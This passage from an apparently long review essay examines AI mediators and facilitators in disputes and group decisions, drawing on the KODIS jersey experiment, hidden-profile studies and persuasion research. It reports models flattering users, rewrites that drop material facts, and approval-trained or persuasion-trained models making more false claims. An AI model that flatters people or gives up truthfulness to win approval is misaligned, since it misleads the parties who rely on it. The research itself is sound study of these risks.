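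Google's Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the main judge of the discussions, so its scores may have been biased toward habits of argument that it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages, and found them consistent. The index doesn't measure whether people's reasons are true.

The groups also never wrote a joint statement, so the study can't show that reflection makes agreements more specific. But some of the high-scoring messages that Li and colleagues quote are specific. One participant wanted police to use facial recognition only after an incident and with a warrant. Another suggested that people who are sick or injured could meet the Medicaid requirement with 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering. Proposals like these give a mediator something more definite to work with than a shared wish for safety or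 fairness.

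## Experiments with two parties in a dispute

To settle a dispute over a purchase, a debt or a shared kitchen, somebody has to pay, give something up or apologize, whereas people who endorse a statement about smoking in the home don't have to do anything afterward. Either party to a dispute can also refuse to settle. Researchers first tested language models on such disputes using invented messages, and later with real people who lost money if the talks failed.

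### Early systems

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an online platform that used GPT-4 to help settle small legal disputes. GPT-4 could rewrite a party's angry message, draft a message for a human mediator, or act as the mediator itself. Its instructions as mediator were to stay neutral and guide the parties toward "an amicable settlement that is acceptable to both parties."

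Although the instructions didn't mention facts, GPT-4 asked about them in several invented disputes. When a tenant and a landlord disagreed about whether the tenant had reported a leak, it asked her when and how she had done so. It also suggested compromises. In a dispute over a camera that broke in the mail, it told the seller that the packaging was partly to blame. Westermann and colleagues considered this a risk because a mediator should not seem to take a side, although the remark was correct if the seller had packed the camera badly.

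The rewritten messages were calmer but sometimes less faithful to the originals. One person wrote to a friend who owed them $1,000, "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" GPT-4's version proposed that they discuss the debt "as friends." Another person wrote that he had told his neighbor on April 3 about an overhanging tree, which he later cut down. GPT-4's version said only that he had noticed the tree that day, but whether he had warned the neighbor could matter a great deal in deciding who was at fault. The platform showed each rewrite to the sender, who could reject it.

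*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with members of the research team, who had no mediation experience, on 50 invented disputes of four messages each. Raters, who also had no training, found the model's choice of how to intervene at least as good as the human's in 62% of disputes, and its messages at least as good in 84%.

In one dispute, a person refused to take an embarrassing picture of someone else off social media. The human mediator wrote that keeping the picture up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both people found funny, and the rater preferred this. The raters scored messages on understanding, impartiality, empathy and the quality of the resolution, but not on whether statements about the law were correct. If the human mediator was right, the person in the picture learned something important from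 that message and nothing comparable from GPT-4o's.

### The jersey dispute as an experiment

The jersey dispute comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of online role-plays with 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries. The researchers wrote the scenario with a specialist in dispute resolution and designed it to make people angry. About 18% of disputes between two people ended in impasse, although walking away usually cost the participants money.

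Hale and Gratch added mediators. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller and had GPT-4o play the buyer in every dispute. The mediator was an AI in 55 disputes and another person from the same recruitment website in 50. The other 59 had no mediator. After the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could propose final terms or walk away.

The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions: let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and intervene if necessary. Both could comment after every message and see how much each party cared about each issue. In the AI version, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to the parties. The human mediators earned a larger bonus if the deal captured more of the possible joint gains.

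Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four goals. Hale and Gratch gave the buyer the average weights from the KODIS data.

| Issue | Buyer's goal | Points | Seller's goal | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Get one | 57 | Avoid giving one | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review of seller | Keep it up | 14 | Have it removed | 30.3 |
| Seller's review of buyer | Have it removed | 16 | Keep it up | 15.7 |
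| Apologies | Receive one | 13 | Receive one | 15.1 |

A party's score is

*U* = *w*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*ℓ*₂ + *w*₃*ℓ*₃ + *w*₄*ℓ*₄,

where each *w* is the number of points the party put on an issue, and each *ℓ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the party achieved its goal. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both parties. If anyone walks away, both score zero. Adding the two scores gives the joint points, which is how Hale and Gratch measured joint gains.

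With the average seller's weights, four possible endings score as follows.

| Ending | Buyer | Seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trade: full refund, both reviews removed, both apologize | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| The same, but with a partial refund | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| Both dig in and sign: no refund, both reviews stay, no apologies | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Both dig in and walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

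The full trade gives the highest possible total score. On the refund and each review, whoever cares more gets their way, and neither party loses points by apologizing. Yet the seller would score higher with a partial refund, so the parties still have something to bargain over.

The last two endings leave the money, the jersey and the reviews where they were. They differ only in whether the parties signed an agreement, but signing is worth 68.6 points. This scoring therefore rewards agreement for its own sake, and no party can score higher by refusing a bad deal. Outside the experiment, a seller who rejects an unjustified refund demand keeps the $75 the jersey cost, whether or not anyone signs.

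Hale and Gratch also measured how much room each pair had for useful trades, which they call integrative potential:

IP = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

Here **b** and **s** list the buyer's and seller's points for each issue. **b** · **s** is the sum of the products of the two parties' points on each issue, and |**b**| and |**s**| are the square roots of the sums of each party's squared points. IP is 0 when both parties divide their points in the same proportions, and it approaches 1 when they care about different things. For the buyer and the average seller, **b** · **s** is about 3,089 and |**b**| |**s**| is about 3,353, so IP is only 0.08. A seller who put all 100 points on removing the buyer's review would raise it to 0.77. The formula is a rough guide, since even the average pair can nearly double its joint points by moving from the signed stand-off to the full trade.

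### What the AI mediators changed

The talks ended in impasse in 26 of 55 disputes with the AI mediator (47%), 32 of 59 with no mediator (54%) and 29 of 50 with a human mediator (58%). Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = .53). Hale and Gratch would have needed more than 300 disputes in each group to detect an 11-point gap reliably, so their experiment was too small to show whether AI mediation produces more settlements.

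The sellers did become calmer. GPT-4.1 rated the emotion in their messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion, which combined anger, fear and sadness, averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after. It did not fall reliably after human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5 mini would have intervened. Human raters agreed moderately with GPT-4.1 about anger but hardly at all about fear or sadness.

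The result for joint gains is weaker. As integrative potential rose, pairs with the AI mediator tended to earn more joint points than pairs with a human one, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .056). Because walking away counts as zero points, the AI mediator could have produced this pattern by helping people find better trades or by keeping more of them from walking away. Hale and Gratch left the unmediated disputes out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the AI mediator helped or the amateur human mediators made things worse.

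The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute, it asked whether the parties would accept a return for a full refund, or a partial refund with the buyer keeping the jersey and both updating their reviews. A human mediator in another dispute wrote that both parties would "have to make some compromises." Specific proposals like the AI's might explain the possible increase in joint gains, but Hale and Gratch did not test this.

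Having GPT-4o play the buyer is a serious limitation. More than half of all disputes ended in impasse, about three times the rate for disputes between people in the KODIS data. GPT-4o may have been more stubborn than a human buyer or quicker to leave. The human mediators were also novices, and a trained mediator would probably have offered more than a reminder to compromise.

### Why nobody could be right about the listing

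None of the measures assessed who was right about the listing, and the scenario made that impossible to determine. Hale and colleagues told the buyer that the website had clearly offered a jersey of the basketball star Kobe Bryant, and that the seller had since removed Bryant's name. They told the seller that the website had clearly offered a jersey for no specific player. They gave the two sides different versions to encourage an argument over the facts, and there was no actual listing to check.

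The AI mediators asked the parties for evidence more often than the human mediators did, but the parties had none to show. In one KODIS exchange, the seller tells the buyer to read the website and offers to send a link. The buyer replies that the seller changed the site after the sale. A mediator aiming only for accuracy could do little more than tell them the evidence didn't settle the matter.

A mediator can take a position on the facts without mentioning them. Hale and Gratch reproduce two of the AI's trade-off messages, and in both the buyer would pay to ship the jersey back. That is reasonable if the buyer misread the listing, but if the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller should arguably pay. A buyer who wanted to end the argument might accept the charge without noticing that it implied the buyer was at fault.

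Researchers could make the question answerable by writing one true listing and letting the mediator ask for a dated copy. Afterward, they could ask both parties what the listing had offered and compare the answers with whether the parties settled. This could show whether a mediator who establishes the facts makes a settlement more likely or only makes one party angrier.

### Novices who acted like the model

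Two earlier studies produced more favorable results for AI, but their methods were less direct. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT models read finished KODIS disputes and decide when a mediator should have stepped in. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at greater length. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the need for a mediator at 5.5 on average in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled. When 106 people compared its interventions with those of novices, 71 thought the model's would be more effective. But the disputants never saw either set of interventions, so the 106 people were guessing what would have worked.

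For the second study, the researchers ran 98 live disputes in which people played both disputants and the mediator. When the mediator intervened, 81% of disputes settled, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o then read each conversation without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have intervened. The impasse rate was 11% in the half of disputes where the human mediator's timing was closest to the model's, and 29% in the other half. When the human intervened for the same kinds of reasons as the model, impasse was also less likely, and disputants felt better about the outcome and each other.

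Hale and colleagues take this as a sign that language models could mediate well, but easy disputes might produce the same pattern. If the buyer and seller are polite, the novice and the model both have little reason to speak, so their timing matches, and the parties probably settle anyway. In a heated dispute, the novice and the model have more chances to differ in their timing, and the parties are less likely to settle whatever the mediator does. The later experiment by Hale and Gratch is better evidence because sellers dealt directly with an AI mediator. The mediator's effect on impasse was not statistically significant.

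### Judged accuracy and tested accuracy

Some studies report on accuracy, but mostly as participants perceived it. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 participants in South Korea on court-annexed mediation, which takes place as part of a court's handling of a case. Park varied whether a chatbot acted as the mediator and whether AI or a person drafted the settlement proposal. Participants were skeptical of AI at first, but less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. They judged the AI-drafted proposals fairer and more accurate than the human-drafted ones.

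In the 2026 summary, Park attributes people's acceptance and satisfaction to how fair and accurate they thought the plans were. But an earlier abstract, *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), reports that neither a chatbot mediator nor an AI-drafted plan significantly changed people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process. Both findings could be true if people were more willing to accept plans they thought were good, but distrust of AI made them less willing.

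The experiment also suggests that explanations affect how accurate a mediation seems. Explaining the general rules raised judged accuracy and acceptance, but only when the mediator was a chatbot. Explaining the reasoning in the particular case backfired when a person had written the proposal. Judgments of accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation helped people recognize a sound plan or persuaded them that a poor plan was sound.

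To test a mediator's accuracy, researchers need something to compare its work with. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a practitioner describes giving a language model the documents from twelve anonymized disputes. After the practitioner had carefully refined the prompts, the model proposed a figure within 10% of the actual settlement in every case. The predictions are impressive, but the test only measures whether the model can tell what people will agree to. If a rich company had worn down a small supplier until the supplier accepted half of what it was owed, a model that proposed half would have scored as accurate.

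Measures of efficiency leave the same gap. *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, a registered field experiment, planned to use AI predictions in a random half of 5,000 loan-default cases. It listed time spent, number of sessions, settlement rate and debt collected as its main outcomes. A system could improve all of these while persuading borrowers to pay money they did not owe.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) reports one of the few real tests of accuracy, in this case fidelity to the parties' preferences. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with imaginary roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests, and each talked privately for eight to ten minutes with either a GPT-4o system or a professional mediator. The system estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

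However, having information about what the students wanted did not make the system better at preparing them to compromise. It affirmed what they said in 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the professionals. After talking to the AI, students rated the issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus suggest that the praise made students more attached to their positions. That is plausible, but the groups were small and no negotiation followed.

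The researchers then told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask whether the student's hopes were realistic. With 22 new students, the rate of affirmation fell to 17%. Unlike users of the first version, these students became significantly more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A mediator that challenges people may help them see their situation more accurately, but they may like it less, so developers who rely on user ratings could end up removing the challenges.

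### Proposing terms without being told to

Because their AI mediator proposed so many solutions, Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean toward evaluative mediation. But evaluative mediators also judge the merits of each side's case, and the AI did much less of that. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI mediators in negotiations, lists a separate problem-solving style, in which the mediator clarifies issues, generates options and encourages compromise to reach a settlement. The AI in the jersey dispute fits this description better, and Riskin's later word "directive" would also suit it.

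It is also unclear how much of this tendency comes from the models themselves. Hale and Gratch did not tell the AI to propose terms, but they did ask it to help the parties reach agreements that benefited both, and they showed it exactly what each party valued. That would give any mediator good reason to suggest a trade. The human mediators had the same goal and information but rarely suggested trades, which may be because they were novices. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, it was the humans who often proposed very specific solutions or even assigned fault, and the raters marked them down for it.

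If the tendency is real, it has an obvious benefit, because angry people often miss trades that would help them both, and a concrete proposal gives them something to accept, reject or change. But when a mediator proposes terms, its mistakes about the law or the facts can end up in the settlement. A mediator who only asks questions can do little harm this way, because the parties supply the terms. Such mistakes are a practical concern, since the model cited few of the relevant legal provisions in Chen and colleagues' simulated disputes.

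Parties also need to know which parts of a proposal are judgments about the facts and which are only ways to end the dispute. A half refund might mean that the mediator thinks the seller is partly at fault, or only that both sides might accept half. An AI mediator could say which it means and show how its terms depend on what happened. In the jersey dispute, it could propose that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund. The seller would pay for shipping if the listing named Kobe Bryant, the buyer would pay if it didn't, and they would split the cost if nobody can find out.

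## Experiments where the group's answer can be checked

In the jersey dispute, nobody could tell whether a settlement matched the facts, because the researchers had never written a listing. Psychologists who study group decisions avoid this problem with a task in which the group has to find an answer the researchers already know. The task only partly models mediation, because the members have no quarrel with one another, but it lets researchers score agreement and accuracy separately.

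### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985. In this task, a group tries to choose the best of several options, and each member knows only some of the facts. Researchers hand out the facts so that the best option looks mediocre to most or all members until they pool what they know.

In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo are hiring, and the best candidate is the one with the most strengths.

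| Candidate | Strengths all three know | Known only to Ana | Known only to Ben | Known only to Cleo | Strengths each member sees | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each group member sees three strengths for candidate B and two for candidate A. If they start by saying whom they prefer, they all say B and quickly agree to hire the wrong person, even though everyone has been honest.

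Sharing some of the facts may not be enough. If Ana mentions the strength that only she knows, Ben and Cleo see three strengths for A, which puts it level with B, while Ana still sees two. If Ben then mentions his, Cleo can tell that A is best, but Ana and Ben still see a tie and will find out only if Cleo speaks up.

Groups make the correct answer harder to find. They spend more time on facts that everyone already has than on facts that only one person has, and they tend to discount information that counts against their first preference. Quiet members may never mention what they know.

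Researchers can't mark a group's answer right or wrong when the group comes to agree about the minimum wage in a Habermas Machine experiment, or when it divides money among charities. A hidden-profile task has a correct answer, so researchers can separate the groups that agreed on it from those that agreed on a wrong one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) recommends making this distinction in any study of simulated groups, "because high agreement can coincide with high error."

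### A facilitator that did not know the answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used the task to test an AI facilitator on 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group discussed three candidates for a faculty job by text chat. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Everyone saw four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most ratings of exceptional. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but one member's information favored A, another's favored B and the third's favored C. After at least five minutes of discussion, the members voted separately. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three members chose the right candidate.

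A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages only that member saw. The rest had one facilitator that wrote to the whole group. Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated how helpful each of three actions would be, from 0 to 100:

- summarizing the ratings that had come up so far
- prompting a member who had contributed little
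- arguing for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind.

The facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was right. But the shared facilitator's instructions listed which attributes each member knew about, so it could ask the right person about teaching. A mediator in the jersey dispute would not usually know which party had kept a copy of the listing.

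With either kind of facilitator, 56.5% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.15 to 6.28), but a gain this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = .022 for each kind of facilitator).

Facilitated groups were also more likely to be unanimous about a candidate, right or wrong. Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.11 for the private facilitators and 4.75 for the shared one. The odds of unanimity are the number of unanimous groups divided by the number of split ones. With 46 groups in each condition, only one set of whole numbers fits both ratios. Without a facilitator, 23 groups were unanimous and 23 were split, so the odds were 1. The odds were 37/9, or 4.11, with private facilitators and 38/8, or 4.75, with the shared one. Subtracting the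 groups that were unanimously right gives the number that were unanimously wrong.

| Facilitator | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 | 65% |
| Private | 26 | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Shared | 26 | 12 | 8 | 68% |

The facilitators therefore increased agreement much more than they increased the chance that an agreement was right. If the facilitated groups had agreed as often as they did but been right in only 65% of those cases, 24 or 25 groups in each condition would have been unanimously right, instead of 26. About three in ten unanimous decisions were wrong with or without a facilitator. Knowing that an AI had guided the discussion would have given someone little more reason to trust a unanimous decision.

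This is still a good result for the facilitators. If they had produced agreement by pushing undecided people toward whichever candidate was ahead, the groups should have been wrong more often. Groups that agreed on a candidate at random would have been right a third of the time, and these were right about twice as often. However, the main measure counts every split group as a failure, even if two of its three members chose correctly, so it can't show how much of the result came from changing people's minds about the candidates and how much from bringing a lone dissenter into line with a majority that was already right.

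The transcripts suggest that the two versions worked differently. Groups with the shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not reliably more than groups with none. Córdova and colleagues also checked whether the facts each member had seen by the end were enough to show that A was best. They were enough for at least two members in 23 groups with the shared facilitator, 18 with none and 13 with private ones. Yet the groups with private facilitators were right as often as those with the shared one.

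So private facilitation seems to have helped people agree on the right candidate without pooling more facts. Luck must have played a part in some cases. In 19 groups across the experiment, no member had seen enough to show that A was best, but 7 of those groups chose A unanimously, and 6 of the 7 had a facilitator. This analysis is exploratory and the numbers are small.

Another odd result is that the facilitator increased agreement even though it was instructed to challenge it. Hearing the case for a rival candidate may have reassured people that they had considered the alternatives. But the facilitator could also summarize and prompt, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the three actions increased agreement.

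The shared facilitator and the private ones had the same success rate, but participants rated the shared one higher on all eight survey questions, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Someone choosing between them by user ratings would therefore have picked the shared facilitator, with no gain in accuracy.

### More facts but no better decisions

In a larger experiment with a less encouraging result, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a fictional city for an international sporting event. If each advantage counts as +1 and each drawback as −1, the full set of facts gives Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to each member. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a short message encouraging everyone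 to share what they knew, and the rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

GPT-4o got groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator did. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unfacilitated groups. One reason may be that GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

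The decisions didn't improve. Most members named Eldoron, the best city, as their group's choice in 31% of groups with no facilitator, 21% with the short message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with GPT-4o. These differences could easily be due to chance. Overall, 74 of the 281 groups chose Eldoron, fewer than expected if they had picked at random.

Nearly all the groups agreed, however. In 254 of them, all five members named the same city. Even if these included every group that chose Eldoron, at least 180 groups agreed unanimously on an inferior city. Participants in every condition also reported that they had done well, and more than three-quarters said they would rather repeat the task with the same group than with a new one, even though most of the groups were wrong.

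Missing facts explain only part of the failure. If the groups had added up the advantages and drawbacks they mentioned, 60% of the unfacilitated groups and 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups therefore had enough information but still chose another city. Their choices followed what people said about Myloria more closely than what they said about Eldoron, which fits the idea that people's first preference affects how they judge new facts. Alsobay and colleagues caution that participants may not have weighed the facts as the scoring assumes. A group that cared a lot about the weather could reasonably prefer another city.

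The two experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Three | Five |
| Before the discussion | Each member's facts favor a different candidate | Everyone's facts favor the same wrong city |
| How to find the best option | Count the exceptional ratings | Weigh the advantages and drawbacks |
| AI facilitator | GPT-5, which writes when it expects to be useful | GPT-4o, which writes every 90 seconds |
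| Challenges early agreement | Yes | No |
| Pay | Bonus for a unanimous right answer | Flat fee |
| How members report the result | Each votes separately | Each states what the group decided |

The starting preferences probably matter most. Three people who arrive with different favorites have to compare reasons before they can agree, while five who arrive with the same favorite can agree at once, and a facilitator who only asks for more facts gives them no reason to reconsider. The simple counting rule must have helped too, because nobody could argue about what the facts meant once they were shared. The last row explains some of the difference in unanimity, since people can report the same group decision while privately preferring different cities.

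These are guesses, because neither study varied these features one at a time. Alsobay and colleagues have published their software and data, so other researchers could run the same city task with a facilitator that argues against early agreement. If more groups then chose Eldoron, the facilitator's arguments would be the likely cause. Parties to a real dispute can also share a mistake. For example, the buyer and seller may both wrongly believe that a small-claims court would refuse to hear the case. A mediator who only encourages them to talk would probably leave that belief uncorrected.

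### When discussion mainly adds confidence

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a proposed way to supervise advanced AI, in which two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The questions had known answers and concerned science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or just lost interest in research on them. People chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In one condition, they then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. A human coordinator encouraged everyone to take part but offered no opinion, much as a facilitator would.

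In this condition, reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion that followed did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. About 5% of the judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one during the discussion, and slightly more switched the other way.

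Hearing that others agree is a good reason for confidence if they reached their view independently. These judges were all assessing the same debate, so an argument that misled one of them could have misled the rest. Before the discussion, confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Across the debate experiments, 61% of judges were right after reading the debate, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. If discussion makes people more confident whether they are right or wrong, confidence becomes less useful to a mediator deciding whose account to check.

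The effect was worse in a separate condition, where people questioned a single AI model that researchers had assigned to defend either the true or the false answer. Their confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, a change that could be due to chance. The model was assigned to persuade, so it doesn't represent an honest mediator. But the result suggests that a party who hears only the mediator's account, as in a private meeting, may become much more confident without becoming better informed.

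Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, comparing discussion with and without a requirement to reach consensus. In panels of three copies of the same model, the requirement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when consensus was required, compared with 25% otherwise. Discussion without the requirement raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in more varied panels, which had seven judges drawn from several models.

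Seeking consensus doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of three AI models rated research papers and then agreed on a shared rating. The agreed ratings were closer to human experts' verdicts than the average of the models' initial ratings was. The improvement was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Agreeing on a rating leaves more room for compromise than choosing between two answers, where someone has to give in, and this may explain some of the difference in results.

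Results from AI panels may not carry over to people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* found that groups of models did not match how often human groups agree, which makes them a poor substitute for people in research on mediation.

### What training on approval does to truthfulness

None of these researchers trained their facilitators to win people's approval, but the Habermas Machine's developers did. Researchers have not measured how such training affects the accuracy of a mediator's statements. The nearest evidence comes from models trained to persuade people or win over an audience.

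In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. They then used AI to fact-check 466,769 of the models' claims, after comparing its assessments with those of professional fact-checkers. In one method, which closely resembles the Habermas Machine's, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind.

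The researchers tested this selection method on two versions of Meta's Llama. It made the models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence had a larger effect. This was the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried, but it also made a March 2025 version of GPT-4o less accurate. Only 62% of the model's claims were accurate when it followed this strategy, compared with 78% under the others.

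The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average system in the study made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average system.

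People seem more likely to have been persuaded by the quantity of information than by the false claims in it. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims may be a side effect, because a model that produces more information gets more of it wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the idea that quantity persuades. AI systems in that study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted how much the AI could write, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the human experts.

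In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. Another model, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the two models on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the two models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles.

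| Model and task, with training on the audience's thoughts | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content, which included falsehoods, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight. Some falsehoods were small. One post raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80, and a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

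The study's most quoted figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most messages remained accurate, and Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training. Training on approval often made these models less truthful, but usually by a few percentage points at most.

Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor El and Zou tested a mediator. A persuader can make a false claim with no one there to contradict it, but a mediator writes for at least two parties, and the party hurt by a false claim has a reason to object. This is weaker protection against errors that suit both parties or that neither would notice. A mediator can also win endorsement with a vague statement, such as a call for fair pay, which makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Training on persuasion makes a model's arguments less accurate, but training on endorsement might instead make a mediator's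 statements vaguer.

Researchers could test whether selecting statements for endorsement favors false claims, using data much like what they already have. The 2022 DeepMind system wrote statements both with and without a reward model. Fact-checkers could count the claims in each set and calculate the share that are true. If selection did favor false claims, developers could check every draft first and let the reward model choose only among those that passed. They would probably lose some endorsement, since the most popular draft might fail the check.

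### Groups with nothing to fight over

All the human groups in these experiments shared a goal. In the hiring task, everyone earned the bonus if the group was right, and nobody gained from a particular candidate winning. A member who didn't mention a fact had probably forgotten it or failed to see why it mattered, and a friendly prompt can fix that. A prompt won't do much when a seller is hiding facts on purpose. In the bargaining game at Columbia, where players could gain by bluffing, many lied even to the computer.

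Alsobay and colleagues accept that contentious or competitive settings may need more sophisticated facilitation than theirs. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help a group that has no decisive fact to uncover.

Researchers could give members of the hiring task conflicting interests and still know which candidate is the right choice. They could pay each member a bonus if the group hired the candidate that member had favored at the start, and a smaller bonus if the group chose correctly. The member with the decisive fact would then sometimes lose money by revealing it. A facilitator might still persuade the groups to agree, and researchers could check from the votes whether they had agreed on the right candidate or on the one whose supporter had held out longest.

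## Evidence on who gains influence: active parties, quiet parties and the mediator itself

When nobody can check a group's answer, it matters more whose views the answer reflects. An AI mediator can favor one party even if its developers told it to be neutral. It may give more weight to whoever writes more, writes first, exaggerates, or writes in a style the model interprets more accurately. The model may also have its own biases.

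One way to measure a party's influence is to change what that party tells the mediator, keep everything else the same, and see how much the result changes. Equal influence isn't always the aim. If the jersey buyer has a dated copy of the listing and the seller has only a memory of it, the buyer's evidence should count for more. Unequal influence is a problem when a party gains it for reasons unrelated to the facts or to what that party has at stake.

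### Writing more or writing first

A model that summarizes a dispute works from what the parties write. If one party writes five paragraphs and the other writes one, most of the material it can use comes from the first party. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to lengthen one party's account without changing that party's position, and no one seems to have tested this directly with a mediator.

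The closest evidence comes from large groups, where the more numerous side writes most of the text. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions and had another 4,500 people rate AI-written summaries. They used these ratings to train a small model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a particular person's opinion. They then gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI will change life, and asked each writer whether they thought most Americans held a different view.

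All 18 language models wrote summaries that represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores. Zhu and colleagues think the tariff gap was larger because fewer people held minority views on tariffs, which made those views easier for a model to overlook.

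Some gap is unavoidable, since a short summary can't give a view held by 50 people as much space as one held by 800. People can also be wrong about whether they are in the minority, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.48). In a second analysis of all ten questions, a program picked out opinions unlike the rest. The gap for these opinions averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random, but an unusual opinion will naturally be less similar to a summary of the others. The study is good evidence that minorities get less coverage than majorities, but it doesn't show that they get less than their share.

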